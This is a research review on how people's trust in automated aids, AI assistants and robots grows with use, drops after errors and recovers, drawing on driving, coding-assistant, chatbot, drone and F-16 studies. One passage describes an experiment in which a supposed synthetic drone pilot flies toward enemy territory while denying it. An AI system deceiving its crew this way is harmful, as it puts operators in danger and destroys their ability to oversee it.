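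However, the evidence that trust kept growing is weak. Ratings made after the drives did not change significantly across the five sessions. The significant differences between drives all involved the rating made before the first drive, when nobody had yet used the car, so the clearest gain came from using the system for the first time. Trust fell only slightly between drives, and the statistical test that supports the overall pattern includes the fifth drive, in which a deliberate failure lowered trust.

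If trust does slip between sessions, researchers who ask for ratings only at the end of each session will overestimate how much operators trust the system when they next use it.

The second experiment kept 23 of its 25 participants, after one felt sick and another had technical problems. They drove the same route, but five times per drive the car reached a limit, for example at a difficult left turn or in heavy rain. Each time, it told the driver to take over and stopped driving itself four seconds later. Average trust was 3.21 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.54 in the first experiment. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing these limits helps drivers calibrate their trust.

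But the lower average may reflect who took part. The people in the second experiment already trusted the car less before their first drive, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, when they had not yet encountered a limit. The researchers ran one experiment in spring 2024 and the other in autumn, so they did not assign people to the two groups at random. The change in trust over the five drives also did not differ significantly between the groups.

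In both experiments, the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road stayed at about 20 percent across drives, perhaps because the warnings kept it from going higher. In the first experiment, single glances away seemed to grow longer up to the fourth drive and then shorten in the fifth, although the researchers did not test this statistically. They suggest that glances shortened because drivers expected something unusual in the last session. The same problem can arise in any study whose participants know when it will end.

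About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car failed to react to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and to a construction barrier in its lane 50 metres after the sign, and it gave no warning.

| | No earlier limits | Five limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Had not intervened by the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

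Drivers who had met limits reacted significantly faster, though there were too few near misses and collisions to distinguish any difference in them from chance. Nkusi and colleagues argue that a few trouble-free drives can make people dangerously slow to intervene. The experiments cannot confirm such complacency because nobody met the barrier on their first drive, when they might have reacted just as slowly. The drivers who had met limits had also taken over from the car at least 20 times, so practice may explain their faster reactions. Testing for complacency would require another group that meets the barrier on its first drive.

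### Trust may settle while attention keeps slipping

In an on-road study summarised by Nkusi and colleagues, Beggiato and colleagues (2015) followed 15 drivers through ten drives with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. Acceptance of the system levelled off at the second drive and trust at about the fifth. Both followed the power law of learning, in which changes are large at first and shrink with practice.

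Under a power law, trust never stops changing completely. In a simple version, after n drives, the gap between a driver's current trust and its eventual level is 1/n of the gap after the first drive. The gap has therefore shrunk by 80 percent by the fifth drive and 90 percent by the tenth. With only 15 drivers, a researcher could easily miss the last 10 percent, so when trust appears to level off depends partly on sample size. The simulator study ended at the fifth drive, so it could not test for a plateau from that drive onwards.

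Trust sometimes takes longer to settle. Nkusi and colleagues also describe a study in which 49 people used a more highly automated car on five consecutive days. Their trust increased with repeated use, even after an emergency in which they had to take control.

Behaviour may keep changing for weeks. In a four-week trial published in 2021, volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane. They were more likely to take their eyes or hands off the task of driving while using it in the second part of the trial than in the first. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to three more groups, of 10, 10 and 9 drivers, in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. In two groups, the odds of distraction or hands-free driving with Pilot Assist were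 higher in weeks 3 and 4 than in weeks 1 and 2, while the third group was highly distracted from the start.

Reagan and colleagues suggest that drivers in the third group may have done much of their driving in conditions where the system works well. If so, trouble-free hours matter more than weeks, and a military researcher should log hours of use and the conditions during those hours. Two operators who have both had an aid for a month may have very different amounts of experience with it.

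The growth in distraction looks more like complacency than fading novelty, because Pilot Assist still required the driver's attention in week 4. Zhang, in a doctoral thesis at a Munich university, likewise found that people were especially prone to rely too much on AI recommendations after repeated interactions. But distraction is a measure of behaviour, and a driver may look at a phone more often without trusting the car more. The studies of cruise control and Pilot Assist involved different systems and different people, so their results cannot be combined into one timeline, but they are a reason to keep logging behaviour after trust ratings stop changing.

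### A coding assistant and a chatbot

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed computer science students learning to use GitHub Copilot, a language-model tool that writes and explains code. The students rated their trust at the start and end of an 80-minute lecture, which included demonstrations and a short exercise. They rated it again after a 10-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. The analysis covers only the 71 students who answered all three surveys.

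| Students who said their trust had | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| Stayed the same | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

Of the 35 students whose trust rose during the lecture, 17 gained more trust during the project and 14 lost some. Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly, from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15 on a five-point scale, so the large group whose trust was falling wasn't visible in the average.

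The largest change was in students' average agreement that they understood Copilot well enough to predict what it would do next, which rose from 2.59 to 3.58 in the lecture and reached 3.83 after the project. This suggests learning, although the students only said they could predict Copilot's behaviour and did not have to prove it. Novelty may also have contributed. After the lecture, 60 percent of students who had never used Copilot reported a gain in trust, compared with 39 percent of those who had. But this difference was not statistically significant, and newcomers also had more to learn.

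More than half of the students who lost trust during the project blamed incorrect code, and more than half of those who gained trust credited correct code, although all of them used the same tool for the same assignment. A language model's output depends on the prompt and partly on chance, so each student saw different successes and failures. If a unit adopts a decision aid built on a language model, researchers will need a log of what each operator saw, because the model's average accuracy will not explain why one operator's trust rose and another's fell.

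The task also changed between the surveys. The lecture exercise took 13 minutes and the project was much harder, so some students may have lost trust because Copilot faced more difficult work, not because they had used it for longer. Repeating a task of the original difficulty at the end of the project would have separated the effect of difficulty from that of longer use. The students also described failures of a Copilot version from April 2025.

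Akbulut and colleagues found steadier gains when they tested relationship-advice chatbots for five days. People's ratings of how useful the chatbot was and how close they felt to it rose by about 0.15 points per session in every group, whether or not the chatbot had personal information.

However, their ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's replies were did not change. If people had been discovering that the chatbot was better than they had thought, those ratings should probably have risen too. Five days also gave them little chance to find out whether advice about a friendship or a marriage was any good. Growing familiarity is therefore a better explanation than learning. It is also less reassuring, because an operator could warm to a decision aid in the same way without gaining any evidence that it works.

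In the logs, the amount of personal information people shared grew faster when their chatbot remembered earlier conversations than when it did not, but in the questionnaires the people whose chatbot remembered did not report sharing more.

### Several years with a planning system

Few studies last longer than a month. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The experts had come to trust the system even though they could point out its flaws. But its inconsistencies and the frequent efforts to improve it disrupted their trust by making the system harder to understand and control.

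An update to an aid can make operators' knowledge of it out of date and may also bring back the novelty effect, so a trust trajectory that spans three versions is closer to three short trajectories than to one long one. Researchers should record the date of every update and collect trust ratings just before and just after it.

The experts sometimes overrode the system's correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. A researcher who saw only the log of overrides might have concluded that the experts distrusted the system. Kahr's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, also includes an experiment with four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that trust and reliance are related but change differently over time.

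Interviews cannot show what those trajectories looked like. People who now trust a system may misremember how strong their early doubts were. Dropout may also skew the accounts, because interviews about several years of use leave out colleagues who disliked the system and left in its first year.

Measures against complacency may lose their effect with repeated use. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most research on AI-assisted decisions has tested such measures within a single session. One example is making people reason for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion. De Jong warns that people who see the same prompt every day may learn to respond without thinking, as they do with repeated computer warnings. This is a plausible conjecture, and a unit that adopts such a prompt could easily test it by comparing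 how many planted errors its operators catch in the first week and in the third month.

### A drone crew whose trust fell

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found that trust fell with experience. Their 44 participants formed 22 crews for a simulated drone, with one person in each crew planning the route and another taking photographs. Both believed that the pilot was a synthetic agent, but it was a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. The crews flew four missions of up to 40 minutes in one session and six more in a second session one or two weeks later. Their average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 out of 5 after the first session to 3.54 after the second.

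The crews had good reason to lose trust, because the experimenters introduced failures throughout, including some in which the pilot did not understand a message. In the last ten minutes of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying it. The crews then filled in the second trust questionnaire. Two ratings are not enough to tell whether their trust declined slowly over ten missions or dropped in those ten minutes. Another questionnaire just before the attack would have shown which.

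The results are also less certain than they seem. The analysis left out two crews whose results were hard to classify. Across the other 20, the overall difference between sessions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The paper also defines 5 on the answer scale as strong disagreement in one place and strong agreement in another.

In the best-performing crews, agreement with "I enjoyed working with the synthetic agent" fell from 3.19 to 2.55. This decline resembles fading novelty, but the cyber-attack may explain it too. Enjoyment is worth tracking separately from trust because an operator can get bored with an aid and still believe it works.

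### Twenty-eight days in one sitting

Asking people to imagine long-term use avoids the expense of observing it for months. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari during which a robot at home fed their cat. For each day, participants chose between an enjoyable trip into the jungle and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help if necessary. The robot worked without fault for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. The cat died if the participant went into the jungle on those days.

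| | Before the safari | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 cats had died. Trust rose quickly at first and then more slowly, much as it did for the drivers with adaptive cruise control, and almost 80 percent of the rise came in the first imagined week. Since no real days had passed, a run of successes is enough to produce this curve, even without days or weeks of real use. This makes learning a stronger explanation for the early rise in longer studies and reduces the need to explain it by novelty slowly fading.

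The fall in checking is harder to interpret because participants may have become complacent or may have grown tired of watching a video of a boring drive. Operators can also find checking tedious, but in the field they would have to weigh their boredom against real consequences.

Ullrich and colleagues also tested how long first impressions last. Before the safari, some participants watched a video of the robot preparing food successfully, while others saw it fail. Average trust was 6.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. After one imagined week of faultless feeding, the averages rose to 7.6 and 6.8. Good or bad customer reviews made a smaller difference, which also disappeared within the week. However, the study took place in one sitting, so participants saw seven successes within minutes of the video. An operator who uses a system twice a month would need more than three months to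 see seven successes, so a good or bad demonstration might influence her for much longer.

When the passage of time is only imagined, there are also no real gaps between uses. Suppose an operator gains 0.3 points of trust in each session and loses 0.1 before the next. Five sessions on separate days would raise her trust by 1.1 points, but five in one sitting would raise it by 1.5.

A direct test would randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same 28 outcomes, one group in an hour and the other over 28 days. If trust changed in the same way in both groups, researchers could use short experiments to predict the results of long ones with more confidence. Any difference between the groups would show how much elapsed time matters.

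### What carries over to military users

Based on these studies, military users' trust will probably change fastest in the first few uses, so researchers should collect several ratings soon after the baseline. Operators may continue to check the aid less often even after their trust has settled. Some will probably lose trust while the average rises, especially if the aid is a language model that gives each operator different answers.

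The studies are much less useful for predicting how high trust will be or how many weeks it will take to settle. They covered different lengths of time and kinds of user, and each differs from military use in ways that could change the result.

| Study | Real time covered | People analysed | Important difference from military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nkusi and colleagues | 9 to 13 days | 45 of 55 recruited | A collision harmed nobody |
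| Reagan and colleagues | 4 weeks | 29 | Drivers had no crew or commander |
| Shah and colleagues | A lecture and 10 days | 71 who answered every survey | Students could fix the code themselves |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 992 of 1,107 who started | Users had no mission to complete |
| Kahr and colleagues | Several years | Experienced users, through interviews | Nobody was trying to deceive the system |
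| McNeese and colleagues | Two sessions, 1 or 2 weeks apart | 40 people in 20 crews | Crew members were university students |
| Ullrich and colleagues | One sitting | 110 | The danger was imaginary |

It is unclear whether danger would raise trust or lower it, as it might if people are more careful when their lives are at stake. Ullrich and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated smoke and a real fire alarm, in which people followed an evacuation robot even after they had seen it make mistakes. In earlier experiments in virtual environments, people had not followed a faulty robot. Soldiers under fire may therefore rely on an aid more than they would in a calm simulator study.

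Dropout also works differently in armed forces, because an operator who refuses to answer questions about an aid may still have to use it. A civilian who dislikes a chatbot can quit both the study and the chatbot at once.

The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of long absences. The longest controlled break in these studies was two weeks, but a service member may be away from a system for months. The declines in trust seen in the driving simulator can't be extended to months at a constant rate. If trust fell by 0.1 points every two days, it would fall by 4.5 points in three months, which is more than the whole range of a five-point scale. The decline must slow at some point, but none of these studies shows when. Even a three-year study of military pilots, covered in a later section, can answer that only if it records when each pilot was away. A unit could measure the change easily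 by asking operators to rate their trust on the last day before a long absence and again on the first day back, before they touch the system.

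## How trust breaks down after errors and whether it can be repaired

Researchers can measure the effect of an absence with two trust ratings, but they need at least three for an error, because trust falls when the operator learns of the error and may then recover, with or without help.

### Three ratings and a comparison group

In a hypothetical study, 60 operators see an aid miss a column of vehicles. A researcher randomly picks 30 of them to hear an explanation of the miss and tells the rest nothing. All 60 rate their trust in the aid from 1 to 7 before the miss, immediately after it, and again after the first group has heard the explanation.

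| | Before the error | Straight after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard an explanation | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Heard nothing | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Trust rose by 1.5 points among those who heard the explanation and by 1.0 among those who did not, so the explanation added 0.5 points. Without the comparison group, the researcher would attribute the full 1.5 points to the explanation, three times its real effect.

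Without the rating taken before the error, nobody could tell how much the error reduced trust or whether a later rating of 4.5 is a full recovery. It would be for an operator who started at 4.5, but not for one who started at 6.5.

The rating straight after the error is the easiest to leave out, since random assignment makes the final ratings of 4.5 and 4.0 a fair comparison on average. But groups of 30 can differ by chance. If trust among the operators who later heard the explanation had fallen only to 3.5, it would have risen by 1.0 afterwards, the same as in the other group, and the final ratings would still be 4.5 and 4.0. The final rating is also needed, because without it the study could not measure whether trust recovered after the error.

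The second of the three trust ratings has to come before the explanation, and both groups need the same amount of time and the same later experience of the aid. Even then, three ratings can't show whether a repair lasts, so researchers need further waves of ratings, which they can analyse using a growth model with a break at the error.

### One wrong all-clear in a house search

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran this design twice, once with 64 civilians and once with 65 military participants recruited through the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Participants watched first-person videos of someone searching two abandoned buildings in virtual reality. A small drone flew ahead and reported at the start of each floor whether it had detected danger.

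On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle, and participants rated their trust in it. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but participants ran into a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode, and then rated their trust again. About half of them then heard the drone attribute the error to a faulty camera and add "I am sorry this put you in danger", while the rest heard nothing. On the third floor, the drone again reported that the way was clear, and participants gave their last rating before learning whether it was right.

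Every participant saw both buildings and believed that each had a different drone. One drone's reports included a level of certainty, such as 70 percent for the wrong all-clear, and the other's did not. Each trust rating was the average of a participant's responses to eight statements on a six-point scale.

| Average trust | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| Straight after | 2.73 | 2.71 |
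| At the end | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Drone that stated its certainty, all ratings | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Drone that did not, all ratings | 3.36 | 3.35 |

The civilians regained about a third of the trust they had lost, and the military participants regained about half. The next table gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation explained by a factor after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. The last two military values are calculated from the published test statistics.

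| Effect | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Trust changed over the three ratings | 0.644 | 0.569 |
| Stating certainty raised trust overall | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Stating certainty changed how trust moved over time | 0.051 | 0.040 (not significant) |
| The apology changed the recovery | 0.077 | 0.031 (not significant) |

Civilians trusted the two drones almost equally before the error, but immediately afterward their trust was 0.43 points higher in the drone that stated its certainty. A viewer who has heard "70 percent" is warned that the all-clear may be wrong, so the thief is less of a surprise. But both drones made the same mistake, and a single error is not enough to establish whether the 70 percent figure was accurate. A drone that claimed 70 percent certainty but was right only half the time might have kept just as much trust.

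Civilians who heard the apology gained 0.80 points between the second and third ratings. Those who heard nothing gained 0.34, also a significant rise, so the apology added about 0.46 points. Kox and colleagues report that civilians in the apology group gave higher ratings overall (3.71 against 3.26), but that comparison is less useful because it includes ratings from before the apology. The published differences imply that the apology group was already about 0.3 points ahead at the first rating. Some of that lead may have carried over from the first building, where the group had heard one apology.

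### Why the apology may have helped only civilians

In a debriefing, a few military participants said that a colleague who makes an error would normally say "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but rarely "I am sorry". Kox and colleagues suggest that the drone's apology went against this custom. They also suggest that an apology can draw attention to the error, although that should apply to civilians too unless soldiers take errors more seriously.

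The two samples differed in other ways. The military participants were all men, aged 20 to 49, while only about half of the civilians were men and none was over 30. The civilians were recruited through social media and survey-exchange services. Any of these differences could change how people respond to an apology, and the experiments can't separate their effects from those of military service.

The online format may also explain the difference between soldiers and civilians. Kox and colleagues had planned to put participants inside the virtual buildings, but because of pandemic rules they showed them about five minutes of video instead. Viewers could neither ignore the drone's advice nor come to harm. Both samples watched the same videos, so the format can explain the difference only if it mattered more to soldiers. Someone who has trained to search real buildings may find it odd to receive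 an apology for a danger on a screen. But the soldiers' trust fell by 1.48 points, close to the civilians' 1.72, so they did respond to the error itself.

Soldiers and civilians may also respond to apologies in the same way. Kox and colleagues analysed the two samples separately and did not test whether the apology's effect differed between them. If an apology helped soldiers as much as civilians, an experiment of this size would still miss the effect about four times in ten. The evidence that the two samples responded differently to stated certainty is even weaker, since the effect sizes, 0.051 and 0.040, are nearly the same. The experiments do not show that apologies fail with soldiers, but they are a good reason not to assume that results from civilians will apply to them.

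### Regret, explanations and deliberate risks

The drone's apology combined an explanation with an expression of regret, so the house-search study can't show which part helped. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, had tested the parts separately. Their 66 participants, mostly students, played a soldier returning to base in a game like a first-person shooter, and an artificial teammate failed to warn them of an enemy. The teammate then admitted that its advice had been wrong and, depending on the group, added an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither.

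Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01, then rose to 4.44. The rise was significant in the group that heard both regret and an explanation (p < 0.001) and nearly significant in the group that heard regret alone (p = 0.056). It was not significant in the groups that heard an explanation alone or neither.

By the middle rating, trust had already fallen further in the group that would later hear both additions than in the groups that would hear only one, although everyone had played the same game up to then. Groups of 14 to 18 people can easily differ that much by chance, and a group whose trust has dropped unusually low is likely to recover some of it whatever it hears. The group that heard neither addition finished with more trust than the group that heard both. A researcher who saw only the final ratings might conclude that apologising does harm, while one who saw only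 the gains would conclude that a full apology works best. The study supports the second conclusion, but not strongly.

Each time the teammate gave advice, Kox and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to follow it, so they had no measurement between the error and the repair message. Participants' willingness to follow advice fell after the error, and neither regret nor explanation made a significant difference to it. An apology may therefore make people feel better about a machine without making them more willing to follow its advice.

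Every group heard the admission "The advice I gave you was wrong", which is close to what the military participants in the house-search study described as normal. A study with soldiers could test directly whether the word "sorry" was the problem by comparing that admission with an expression of regret, the same admission without one, and silence.

Machines can also cause harm by doing what their designers intended. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students scouted for enemy troops in two simulated missions, following a partner that could detect explosives. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. After one mission, the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect it. After the other, the partner said it had chosen the quickest route because time was short. Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability,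 benevolence (whether it acts in their interest) and integrity (whether it is honest and principled).

| | Before the explosion | Straight after | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

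Half the students were partnered with a human soldier and half with a four-legged robot, both characters on a screen. The type of partner made no significant difference.

Every group received an explanation, so some of the increases might have happened without one. Recovery over time would not explain the change in benevolence ratings after the deliberate risk, which fell by another half point while the other ratings rose or held steady. A single trust score would have hidden this drop, because ability ratings rose by about as much as benevolence ratings fell. Researchers who study machines that weigh a crew's safety against the mission should therefore ask about the machine's intentions separately from its competence.

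### Recovery with no repair at all

Trust can start to return within seconds after an error. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied 40 people in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway, where they could watch videos during the drive. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Drivers rated their trust aloud eight times per drive, including 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve.

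Among the 20 drivers who experienced the swerves early, trust dropped after the first one. It was already rising significantly ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it had fully recovered by the end of the drive, without any apology or explanation. With only 20 drivers, a small lasting loss could have gone unnoticed, but most of the lost trust clearly returned. Drivers also watched the road more when the car failed, then returned to their earlier habits as soon as it drove normally again.

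This is why a repair study needs a comparison group. Without one, a researcher who played an apology after the second swerve would have reported that the apology fully repaired trust.

The study also helps explain why one earlier experiment found late failures more damaging to trust, while another found early ones more damaging. Ebinger and colleagues point out that the first used a questionnaire at the end, when a late failure was still fresh. The second added up ratings across the session, so an early failure lowered more of them. When Ebinger and colleagues instead compared ratings just before and just after the failure, trust fell by 31 percent after an early failure and 35 percent after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

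### After the third error

All these experiments involved one or two errors by the same machine. *Three strikes and you are out!*, a 2023 study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, tested what happens when a robot co-worker keeps making mistakes. The robot tried to regain trust with apologies, explanations, denials and promises, but none of them worked after the third mistake, according to Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’*. In the University of Michigan's summary, Robert says that trust "cannot be fully restored" after three violations and repairs, and that this may be a limit.

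Trust probably does not have a general limit of three errors. In the drone experiment that Guo and Yang analysed, most people's trust settled instead of collapsing, despite at least ten errors. Three errors suggest a poor machine if it has done only a handful of tasks, but a good one if it has done a thousand. To test whether the count itself matters, a researcher would have to show two groups three errors each but very different numbers of successes.

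Failed repairs may also be a separate cause of distrust, because a robot that promises to do better and then errs again has broken a promise as well as made a mistake. Esterwood therefore advises that robots master a new task before anyone tries to repair trust in them. The opposite danger, also described in the University of Michigan's account, is that people who have given up on a robot never let it show that it has improved.

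Distrust can also spread to machines that have made no errors. In the error-or-choice study, Kox and colleagues told students that they had a new partner for the second mission, but the students still rated that partner lower on average than the first. De Visser and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which people supervised four automated agents that identified targets. When one agent was right only 70 percent of the time, people who knew how each agent was performing trusted the three faultless ones less than people whose agents were all faultless did. They also checked the faultless agents more often, which was wasted effort. Studies of repair should therefore measure trust in the unit's other systems as well as in the one that failed.

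### Whether goodwill cushions later errors

In De Visser and colleagues' theory, relationship equity is the balance of past experiences between a person and a machine, and it is supposed to cushion later errors. The theory treats the machine's successes, failures, courtesies and apologies as deposits in an "equity bank" or withdrawals from it. It is based partly on research on couples, in which psychologists plot the running total of positive minus negative behaviour during a conversation. Couples whose total keeps rising tend to do better later.

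The theory leaves open how to calculate the balance. De Visser and colleagues describe equity in one place as the difference between accumulated benefits and costs, but in another they recommend using the area under the line that plots the balance over time, which also depends on how long the balance was high.

| Balance after each event | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Area (sum of the four) |
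|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes, then an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| An error, then three successes | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Both operators end with a balance of 1, so they should respond alike to the next error if goodwill is measured by the simple difference. The operator whose aid started well has far more goodwill if it is measured by the area. Anyone testing the theory has to choose a version before collecting data, because otherwise almost any result will fit one of them.

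The driving study offers a little evidence against the idea that earlier good performance reduces the trust lost after a failure. Drivers who experienced the failure late had about eight more minutes of trouble-free driving beforehand than those who experienced it early, but they lost just as much trust. However, the theory concerns partnerships that last months or years, and eight minutes may be too short to build measurable goodwill.

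A proper test would start with operators who are new to an aid and follow them for several months. A smaller fall in trust after a long good record would not confirm the theory, because the Beta model also predicts this when an experienced operator has more evidence about the aid. To separate the effect of goodwill from that of evidence, the researcher could give two randomly chosen groups aids with identical records of successes and errors, but have only one aid acknowledge its mistakes and thank operators for corrections. After three months, the researcher would plant the same error in a training exercise for both groups and have operators rate their trust before it, straight after it and in the following weeks. If goodwill reduces the trust lost after an error, operators with the courteous aid should lose less trust than operators with the plain aid who started from the same rating.

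De Visser and colleagues also predict that partners with little equity will rely more on formal rules, which a unit could check from its own paperwork. If they are right, crews with a poor history should write more mandatory checks into their procedures, and crews with a good one should let some lapse. Dropping a check because relations are good is not always wise, so the researcher should also record whether the aid's performance justified dropping it.

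### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that repair is too narrow an aim. Trust also drifts when nothing has obviously gone wrong, for instance because a robot moves out of sight, and the amount of trust a team needs changes with the task. A crew may be willing to let a slow rover map an empty building by itself but not to let an unreliable drone fly close to civilians. Webb and Hunt also note that research on apologies, explanations and promises has given mixed results, with none clearly working best.

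One proposal is to "satisfice" trust, which means keeping it good enough for the task at hand. Before a mission, the team agrees how much each robot may do alone and when a person must take over. During the mission, software estimates trust from behaviour, such as how often people override a robot. If trust is too low for the task, the team can try to raise it, or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. If trust is too high, a warning about the robot's limits can lower it.

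Reducing the robot's autonomy is the most useful part of the proposal, because it works even if nobody's opinion of the robot changes. After the aid missed the column, the corporal's commander could have ordered a second person to check every road, and the exercise could have continued safely while the corporal's trust stayed at 2. But the extra checking takes up people's time, perhaps when they have least to spare.

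The main weakness of automatic trust repair is that it relies on uncertain estimates of trust. Webb and Hunt tested one possible measure, how closely a person's movements match a robot's, with 22 participants and found that it correlated with changes in trust. That doesn't establish that the measure would be dependable during a mission. Overrides are also an uncertain measure, because they can rise with workload or orders. Triggering a repair whenever trust falls carries a further risk. If trust has fallen because the robot is failing, the repair could lead people to trust the robot when they are right not to. A gap between trust and the machine's current reliability would be a better trigger.

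### When restoring trust would be a mistake

Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, treats repair as part of calibrating trust. Whether trust should return after an error therefore depends on what the error revealed and whether anyone has fixed the cause.

| What the error revealed | What should happen to trust |
|---|---|
| An occasional miss, at a rate operators already knew about | It should return to its earlier level |
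| A new weakness that nobody has fixed | It should stay lower wherever the weakness matters |
| A new weakness that an update may have fixed | It should rise as the aid passes tests |
| A fault in a different system | It should not have fallen |

Suppose the corporal has seen the aid get 190 of 200 markings right. One more ordinary miss lowers its record from 95 percent to 94.5, so a fall of four points on a seven-point trust scale is far too large, and reminding him of the record would be a fair way to repair his trust. But if the miss showed that the aid can't recognise vehicles driving close together, its overall record is irrelevant. He should keep trusting it with single trucks but not with columns. If an apology brought his rating back to 6, he would be as vulnerable to this kind of error as he was on day 5.

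Some of the recoveries in these experiments look like mistakes of this kind. In the driving study, trust returned in full even though the car had left its lane twice within minutes and nobody had repaired it or explained the cause. Ebinger and colleagues see the slow return of trust as a loss, because drivers miss the benefits of automation in the meantime, and they suggest helping drivers recalibrate. On a real motorway, however, those drivers would be safer if they stayed wary. In the error-or-choice study, students rated the partner's ability higher after learning that its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive, although they still had to rely on the same sensor. Some seem to have blamed the sensor and kept trusting the partner, which makes little sense because the sensor is part of the robot.

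In that study, blaming a sensor restored students' belief in the partner's good intentions, while admitting to a deliberate risk lowered it further. A supplier that wanted high trust ratings would therefore have an incentive to describe every accident as a technical fault. But a soldier needs to know if a robot puts speed before safety, and would then be right to trust its intentions less.

An update does not prove that the aid is now reliable either. If the aid marks the next ten columns without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in four, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range. Thirty in a row would lower that limit to about one in ten. A unit can run such a test on recorded footage in an afternoon and show operators the results, including any misses, before asking them to rate the aid again.

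## What studies of military systems in the field have found

Most of the experiments so far lasted hours or weeks, and a failure rarely put anyone in danger. The US Air Force has spent three years tracking trust in a system that can take over a fighter aircraft seconds before it would hit the ground.

### A system that takes the controls

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of direction or passed out in a tight turn. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16 to prevent this. None could save an unconscious pilot, and the warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

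The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, as Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three design rules for Auto-GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it cannot prevent a collision while it is off.

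To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, the engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers then calculated a "nuisance budget", the time in which Auto-GCAS has to act. It runs from the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance to the last point where the aircraft can still clear the ground. Two arrows on the pilot's display, called chevrons, warn of an approaching recovery by moving towards each other.

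Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the chevrons, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training. But test pilots had unusually good evidence for judging the system. According to Shapiro, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure by autumn 2010. Squadron pilots, who received Auto-GCAS in September 2014, had not seen those recoveries.

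### Three years of surveys and interviews

*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the plan for a four-year field study, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and a large survey that began in April 2015. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of results for F-16 pilots.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
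| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Saves | One early save; good and bad stories | Widely known; video of a student's save | Very well known; an instructor's save too |
| Knowledge | Little, with much confusion | Growing | Part of the pilot curriculum |
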